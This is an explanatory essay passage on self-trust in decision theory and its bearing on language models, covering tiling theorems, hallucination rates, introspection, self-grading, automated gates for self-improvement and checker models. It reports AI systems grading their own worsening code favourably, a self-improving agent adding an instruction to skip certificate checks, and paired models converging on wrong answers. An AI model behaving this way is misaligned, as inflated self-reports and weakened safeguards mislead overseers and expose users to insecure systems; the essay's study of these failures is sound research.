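Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption because it rules out an agent's doubts about its later calculations. Suppose the robot estimates that turning left is worth 8 and turning right is worth 4, but thinks there is a 25% chance that it will miscalculate on Tuesday and turn right. It expects 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 from leaving the choice to its later self, but 8 from rewiring itself to turn left, so it rewires itself.

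Demski and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think this nearly violates the Vingean principle, since the agent must know or overestimate the value of its later action, even though it need not know what that action is.

Action Coordination also still excludes traps like the button game. If an agent expects to press red in the other round, red looks best when it considers one round separately, but pressing green in both rounds is best overall. An earlier version of the proof, in an appendix to the paper, required the agent to be certain that learning one of its actions would never change which other action was best.

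The theorem therefore derives one kind of self-trust from another. It shows that an agent that expects its later choices to be as good as the best it can now identify does not want to interfere with them. This improves on Policy Coordination, because the conclusion depends on the agent's knowledge of how it decides. But the premises already assume most of the trust. An agent with serious doubts about its later reasoning would not meet them, so the theorem gives it no reason to give up those doubts.

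The proof also assumes that the agent can estimate its own estimates, as in step 3. The 2013 work on probabilistic self-reference shows how to do this without contradiction, but not by a method a computer could carry out. The limit on self-modification may be easier to relax, but Demski and colleagues think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience, because an agent that changes itself permanently never finishes seeing the consequences.

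### Giving up on the Löbian approach

The proof of the third theorem does not use Löb's theorem, because the agent never has to establish that its successor's conclusions are true.

A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked Demski how much the Löbian obstacle mattered, and suggested that safety research might be easier if it assumed that some top level of a learning system stays fixed while the rest becomes more capable. Demski replied, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to Demski and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Demski also preferred proving properties of a whole system to proving that each action is safe, and wanted to check what happens when such a proof's assumptions are slightly false.

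Demski still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, as it does for Critch's programs that read each other's code. Even there, Demski hoped to replace Löb's theorem with a related result called Payor's Lemma.

The same post describes tiling results as still very theoretical, even with the changed approach, and far from giving concrete advice that isn't obvious. Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and still did.

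### An agent that has to think before it knows

The conditions of all three theorems in *Understanding Trust* are easiest to meet for an agent that already knows what its beliefs imply. A real agent has to work out those implications, and a logical inductor is a natural model of how it might do so. But an updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Even with sensible starting beliefs, an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn", according to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski edited in May 2026.

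Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the coin puzzle in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay, as it would with a fair coin.

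Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking. One difficulty is that such an agent "observes" its whole list of current credences. A sentence that states the whole list is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a credence, so the agent has no estimate of how likely that list was. Eisenstat has proposed rules for extending the inductor's credences to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with some further requirements, would lead to a better tiling theorem.

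### Actions that might disrupt the agent

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain to occur. The distinction between these and other actions is less clear for a physical agent. A robot that crosses a wet yard may short-circuit part of its memory without intending to change itself. In *Communication & Trust*, a manuscript dated September 2025, Demski drops the separate class and assumes that any action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent itself estimates. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

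### Learning how good one's choices are

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that Demski and colleagues considered too strong. The agent may now expect its later choice to be worse than the best available by up to some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, and the other steps don't enlarge the error, so the agent expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. For the robot that expected 7 from its later self instead of 8, ε is 1, and it gains exactly 1 by rewiring itself. Errors in the agent's beliefs about coordination and about its own decision rule add to ε in the same way.

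To study whether experience can remove these errors, the note uses a theory of limited reasoners that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. The agent repeatedly faces the same decision, keeps estimates of how much each pair of actions earns, and tests any hypothesis that predicts higher earnings than it is getting. Under the note's assumptions, the agent's average error over all rounds shrinks to zero, and so does the average amount by which it prefers to modify itself.

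An agent can keep making large mistakes even as its average error approaches zero. For example, an agent that makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on will have made four such errors after 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.004 per round. If there is a definite gap between the best pair of actions and the next best, the agent chooses the best pair in a proportion of rounds that approaches 100%. We can infer little from either result about an agent that has to decide only once whether to make an irreversible change.

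The agent can also go wrong if it treats one of its choices as evidence about another. Suppose it acts once in the morning and once in the evening. Morning action A earns 0.9 if the agent then takes the better evening action and 0.2 if it takes the worse one. Morning action B earns 0.8 or 0.1, so A is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent believes that it follows A with the worse evening action and B with the better one, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. A self-modification that looked like A and forced the better evening action would seem to be worth 0.9, more than either ordinary choice.

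The note's main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in the other, and that one action is best whatever the agent does elsewhere. One of the two alternatives the note offers is for the agent to check that the action it takes is best for every possible choice in the other situation. This condition is weaker, and the agent can test it using its own estimates. But the guarantee then covers only situations that pass the test, and the best overall policy may fail it.

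Alternatively, the agent can commit itself to exploring. It tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently, so the average reward it loses by exploring approaches zero. In the example, it would eventually try A with the better evening action and find that this pair earns 0.9. The agent then needs no assumption about how its choices are related. It also never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because it can act as the modification would have forced it to without making it. This relies on the fairness assumption, which exploring in this way cannot test, because a real modification might have side effects that the imitation lacks.

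An agent that explores can gain some of the self-trust that Demski and colleagues had to assume, because it judges its choices by how they turned out in the past. This requires the same situation to recur forever with stable rewards, so the method does not work for an agent that faces a decision only once, a limitation acknowledged in the note. The note's theorems cover an agent that changes one of its own responses, but not one that builds a separate successor. If the successor has its own inductor, the two agents may disagree about what each action is worth, and the note does not resolve what happens then.

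## Whether the arguments apply to language models and systems that improve themselves

The agents in the tiling theorems have explicit credences and a fixed rule for choosing actions, but a large language model is not built with either. It is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and then repeats the process. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

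Egan and Elga's limit on how wrong a reasoner can expect to be assumes that the reasoner has coherent credences, knows what they are and has a single set of beliefs. Current language models only partly satisfy these assumptions, so no theorem rules out a model answering 100 questions with great confidence and then describing most of its answers as wrong.

### Which probabilities are a model's credences?

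A language model's next-word probabilities are about text, so the fact that they always add up to 1 doesn't show that the model is coherent. If the narrator of a story thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model continuing the story should give "Sydney" a high probability, whatever answer it would produce if asked directly.

Direct questions do not settle the matter either. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Quito is north of Lima, but 0.7 when asked whether Lima is south of Quito. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" can add up to 1 each time, but the two questions have the same answer, so a coherent reasoner would give "yes" the same credence in both cases.

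She could also ask the model how confident it is, though the number it states may differ from the probability it gave its answer. She can then test its coherence without knowing any right answers. She asks for its confidence in each of 100 answers, and then how many of the 100 it expects to be right. If it is 90% confident in each but expects only 60 to be right, it is incoherent, because it should expect ten errors, as the geologist had to.

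The model may be coherent but still poorly calibrated. If it expects 90 right answers and gets 60, it is overconfident, and Egan and Elga's limit would apply to it in full. It could not then recognise how often it is wrong until it became less confident.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions on many topics and allows them to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

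Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The model with a rate of 59% answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 164. The model with a rate of 4% answers 16 wrongly and declines 384.

A model with a low rate can still give unreliable answers, because the rate does not measure how much the model knows. The table compares two imaginary models on 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
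|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers correctly | 950 | 200 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 32 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 3% | 14% |

Model B guesses much less often, but someone who relies on its answers will be wrong more often.

The rate measures only one kind of distrust, which is how readily a model declines to rely on its own memory. It does not measure the model's confidence. Like the detective who names the butler with credence 0.2, a model may give its best guess without strongly believing it, perhaps because its training never penalised wrong answers. The rate can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

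A model could avoid guessing by declining every question, but one that answers many questions correctly and still rarely guesses must be responding to something that separates what it knows from what it doesn't. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence of such a signal. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside models that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often the model invented facts.

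Zhang and colleagues also report that Steyvers and Peters (2025) found models' confidence judgements to be well calibrated, but attributed this to statistical regularities rather than to the models monitoring their own thinking. This distinction matters less than it seems for Egan and Elga's argument, because a forecaster who reads her probabilities from a table can still have coherent credences and know what they are.

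### Reports on internal states

When a model states that it is unsure, it may be repeating what people write in similar situations. Song and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter test of introspection. To pass, a model has to learn about its own state in a way that is more reliable, or takes less computation, than any method available to an outside observer.

The experiments that Zhang and colleagues review give mixed results on this test. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour in new cases better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some private information. Song and colleagues compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to sentences with the models' statements about those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.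 In another experiment, models could estimate the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, but they did this no better for themselves than for another model.

Both groups could be right if models have private information about what they will answer but not about how probable they find a sentence. The second kind of information matters more for self-trust because it is closer to knowing one's credences.

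In other experiments, researchers alter a network's activity as it runs and test whether the model can detect the change. Lindsey (2026) found that Claude 4 models' ability to detect or control such internal states depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on which layer of the network is involved. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect these alterations, but the alterations still influenced the models. These models resemble the navigator who condemned her compass but kept logging its headings, so the experiment is some evidence that they are fragmented.

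Models sometimes describe their own tendencies accurately. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that models that behave harmfully also rate themselves as more harmful. This does not conflict with Egan and Elga's limit, because a reasoner can do harm without believing anything false. If a model accurately reported that most of its medical answers were false, either its answers would not express its beliefs or one part of it would be evaluating another.

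### One set of weights, many conversations

Training sets a network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. A company can then run many copies of the network at once. All the copies have the same weights, but each has only the text of its own conversation. One copy may have read that a bridge is closed while another sends drivers over it. This disagreement isn't irrational, because the two copies have different information.

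A model shows a more serious failure of unity when it gives different answers to equivalent questions on the same evidence. Egan's picture of a person with several maps fits this well, because the wording of the question seems to determine which map the model uses.

A single conversation is a better candidate for a unified reasoner, because the earlier text remains available to the model. But the model may be consistent within a conversation because it is repeating an error. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a mistake in the text can lead a model's later reasoning towards similar mistakes.

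### Correcting and grading one's own work

Reid thought that a second judgement that supports the first should strengthen it. Whether a model's answers improve when it reviews them depends on how often the review fixes a mistake and how often it spoils a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If its review corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, it ends up with 77 right answers.

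Huang and colleagues found this pattern in 2024. Without outside feedback, the models they tested could not correct their own reasoning errors, and often did worse after revising. Zhang and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found something related in 2025 in models that reason at length before answering, where flawed reflection sometimes strengthened a mistaken belief instead of removing it. Models from late 2026 are newer than all of these and may review their work better. But the arithmetic still applies to them, and a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

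Models also tend to grade their own work generously. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models can often tell their own text from text by others, and that the better a model is at this, the more it favours its own text. According to Pu and colleagues, Song and colleagues published an experiment in 2026 in which a model's code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

Generous grading does the most harm when nothing else measures the result. Suppose a system tries to invent better training methods and decides which ones to keep by reading its own write-ups. If the write-ups overstate the results, it may adopt methods that do not work, and it will not find out unless somebody tests the methods separately.

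This is a greater danger in open-ended research than in programming, where a test can show whether the code works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that benchmarks for AI research mostly cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

### Accepting changes by testing them

Pu and colleagues divide self-improvement into four stages: the system finds a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them and installs the ones it accepts. They call the process recursive only if the system also revises its procedure for making improvements and then uses the revised procedure. Unlike the Gödel machine, current systems evaluate changes by testing them.

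SICA, a programming agent that Robeyns and colleagues described in 2025, edits its own code, and the edited agent writes the next edit. Over 15 edits, its success rate on 50 programming tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, at a cost of about $7,000.

This gain is too large to be luck, but chance could easily explain a difference of a few points between two versions. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the typical chance error in a score is about 7 points. The experiment also does not show whether SICA became better at improving itself or only at programming. To find out, the researchers would have had to let the original agent keep writing the edits and compare the results.

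Pu and colleagues recommend such comparisons for any revised improvement procedure, with the same starting system and total resources. Approving a new procedure is like approving a successor, because it means relying on changes that nobody has seen yet. A comparison can sample a few of those changes but cannot establish that all of them will be good.

Designers who rely on a test must also trust that its tasks reward the right behaviour. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed how this trust can be misplaced with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent improves another and can also revise its own method. They gave it tasks in which web servers had certificates that no recognised authority had signed. The improving agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from impostor servers. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless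 new tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks.

Tests can also miss changes. Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of tests that would detect changes in a programming agent's behaviour. Their tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, missing about two in five, while the tests that came with the software rejected 25.3%. The new tests also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left its behaviour unchanged.

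Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a system will accept a useless change by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, a system that tries 100 of them will accept five on average. Some designs therefore set a limit on the total chance of wrongly accepting a change and divide it among all the updates. For example, the limit could be 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving each time, so that the chance of making even one such mistake is at most 5%. This limits errors caused by luck but does not help if the test measures the wrong thing.

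### A test that is always right

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic test could accept every real improvement and nothing else. They call such a test a gate, meaning a program that reads the current system and a proposed replacement and always decides whether to accept the replacement. They prove that no gate can be right about every replacement, and they checked the proof in Lean.

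Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate, and it can also refer to its own code, by a method similar to Gödel's diagonal lemma. It runs the gate to find out what the gate will decide about it, and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

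- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better.
- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

The gate is in much the same position as the neurologist wearing the device that makes her answer wrong. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If a gate with coins were right at least two-thirds of the time about every replacement, another program could work through all the possible tosses and take the more common answer. That program would always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a replacement that the gate gets wrong, but such a replacement still exists.

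Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every question of this kind about what other programs do. They also show that no program can find an improvement every time a list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that produces the list.

These results concern the worst case, and each half of the requirement is easy to meet separately. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only real improvements if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many others. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not assume that a person is a program that always reaches a decision. This does not show that people would judge better.

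### How scores can rise while performance falls

A gate can be perfect if it only has to judge what a program does within a fixed time. It runs each proposed replacement until the time is up and compares the scores. A replacement then can't trick the gate by running the gate's own code inside itself, because it would not finish in time and would score 0.

Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can still approve updates that make a program steadily worse. In their example, a benchmark gives credit only for tasks that a program solves within a time limit. The original program solves every task, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the program fast enough to get credit for one task but unable to solve another. The table shows the results for ten tasks.

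| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly determines each time that the measured score has gone up, and no program is trying to deceive it. The loss goes undetected because it affects work that takes longer than the limit. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit. It is an open question how quickly performance could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

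The example proves that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. Real systems can have a similar problem, as shown by the model whose code reviews became more favourable as its code got worse. In that case, the measured score was itself a model's opinion, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

### Must a system understand itself to improve?

Zhang and colleagues propose that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a program's ability to simulate its own operation. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex.

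Such programs exist in principle. The theorem that Moser and colleagues use to construct their troublesome replacement implies that one can write a program that simulates its own code for any fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add a part that evaluates the simulation and a part that modifies the code. They prove that a program with this structure can eventually turn itself into any other program, and that a self-contained program needs a similar structure to do so.

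The claim about improvement is a conjecture. Being able to become any program does not imply becoming a better one. Zhang and colleagues argue that present models have only fragments of the ability to simulate themselves, partly because a model's weights are far too large to fit in the text it can read at once. But SICA improved without simulating itself, by relying on an outside benchmark. Natural selection also improves organisms that cannot examine their own genes. Zhang and colleagues can answer that these processes depend on something outside the system, while their conjecture concerns a system that improves entirely by itself.

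Even perfect self-simulation would not give a system a reason to trust itself. A program that simulates itself exactly can predict all its answers, including the wrong ones. To find out which are wrong, it needs a standard for judging them. If the standard is part of the same program, the simulation will also reproduce any faults in the standard.

### What an accurate and trusted system cannot do

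Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, reach a conclusion that seems to set people above machines. They define three properties of a system that may answer a question or abstain:

- It is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

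They prove that no system has all three properties. In their main example, the system has to determine whether a given program always stops. They construct a program G whose input is another program P and a record of the system examining P. G first checks that the record is genuine and that it ends with the verdict "P always stops". If either check fails, G stops at once. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input and outputs something different from P's output.

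Suppose the system is accurate. G runs P only when the system has concluded that P always stops, so that run always finishes and G always stops. But the system can never reach this verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that verdict. G would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible, so it would never stop and the verdict would be false. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can therefore prove that G always stops, but the system itself cannot reach a verdict on G.

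"Trusted" here means that other people assume the system never makes a mistake on any problem and use that assumption as a premise in a proof, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Few people trust a doctor or a compass this strongly. This also differs from self-trust in the arguments of Löb and of Egan and Elga, which is a reasoner's attitude toward its own reasoning.

People have an advantage over the system only because they assume it is accurate. The system may be able to prove that if it is accurate, then G always stops. If it could also assume its own accuracy, it would conclude that G always stops, and that conclusion would make it inaccurate. Smullyan's visitor similarly became inconsistent by believing in her own consistency. A second machine that assumed the first was accurate could solve the problem as easily as a person could.

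The argument would also work in reverse if a program could describe a person's judgements. A machine that assumed she was accurate could then prove something that she could not conclude without error. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that there is a gap between what a system can conclude and what those who assume it is infallible can prove. They do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

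Present language models are not accurate in this sense, since even a model that hallucinates 4% of the time gives some false answers. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for calibrated systems, but their definition of calibration is unusual. For each program, the fraction of the time that the system answers "stops" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of stopping. Forecasters usually count as calibrated if their probabilities are right on average over many cases, and the theorem does not cover systems that are calibrated only in that sense.

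### A checker with the same training

People who cannot assume that a model is accurate often ask another model to check its work. The check is less useful the more the two models make the same mistakes.

A checker helps less when it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a checker approves every right answer. If the checker also catches 16 of the 20 wrong ones, it approves 84 answers, and 95% of them are right. Now suppose the checker has the same training as the model and makes 14 of the 20 mistakes itself. It approves those 14 and catches about 5 of the other 6. Of the 95 or so answers it approves, only 84% are right. Adding many more checkers of the same kind would raise this to 85% at most, because all of them would approve the 14 shared mistakes.

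Training two models together can make this worse. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model wrote tasks and another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident as the answers got worse.

A coherent checker that knows it shares the model's credences is like the husband in Christensen's example, who shares his wife's opinions. To think that the model is mostly wrong, the checker would need different evidence or a different way of judging.

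A checker with the same training as the model it checks may still catch some of that model's mistakes. Because a model picks its words partly at random, some of its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, and a second copy can catch those. A fresh copy also starts without the faulty reasoning that led to the first copy's mistake. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third is easier than finding those factors.

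The checker can also run the code or pass the proof to Lean, so the result depends on more than the model's output. This still leaves some need for judgement, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician wanted to know. If the model and the checker misread her question in the same way, both will accept a correct proof of a theorem she didn't ask about.

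A model from a different company may share fewer mistakes with the first, though companies train their models on much of the same public text. Researchers can measure the overlap by giving both models questions already settled by other means, such as experiment, and counting how many of the first model's errors the second marks as correct. For unsettled questions, they have to assume the overlap is about the same.
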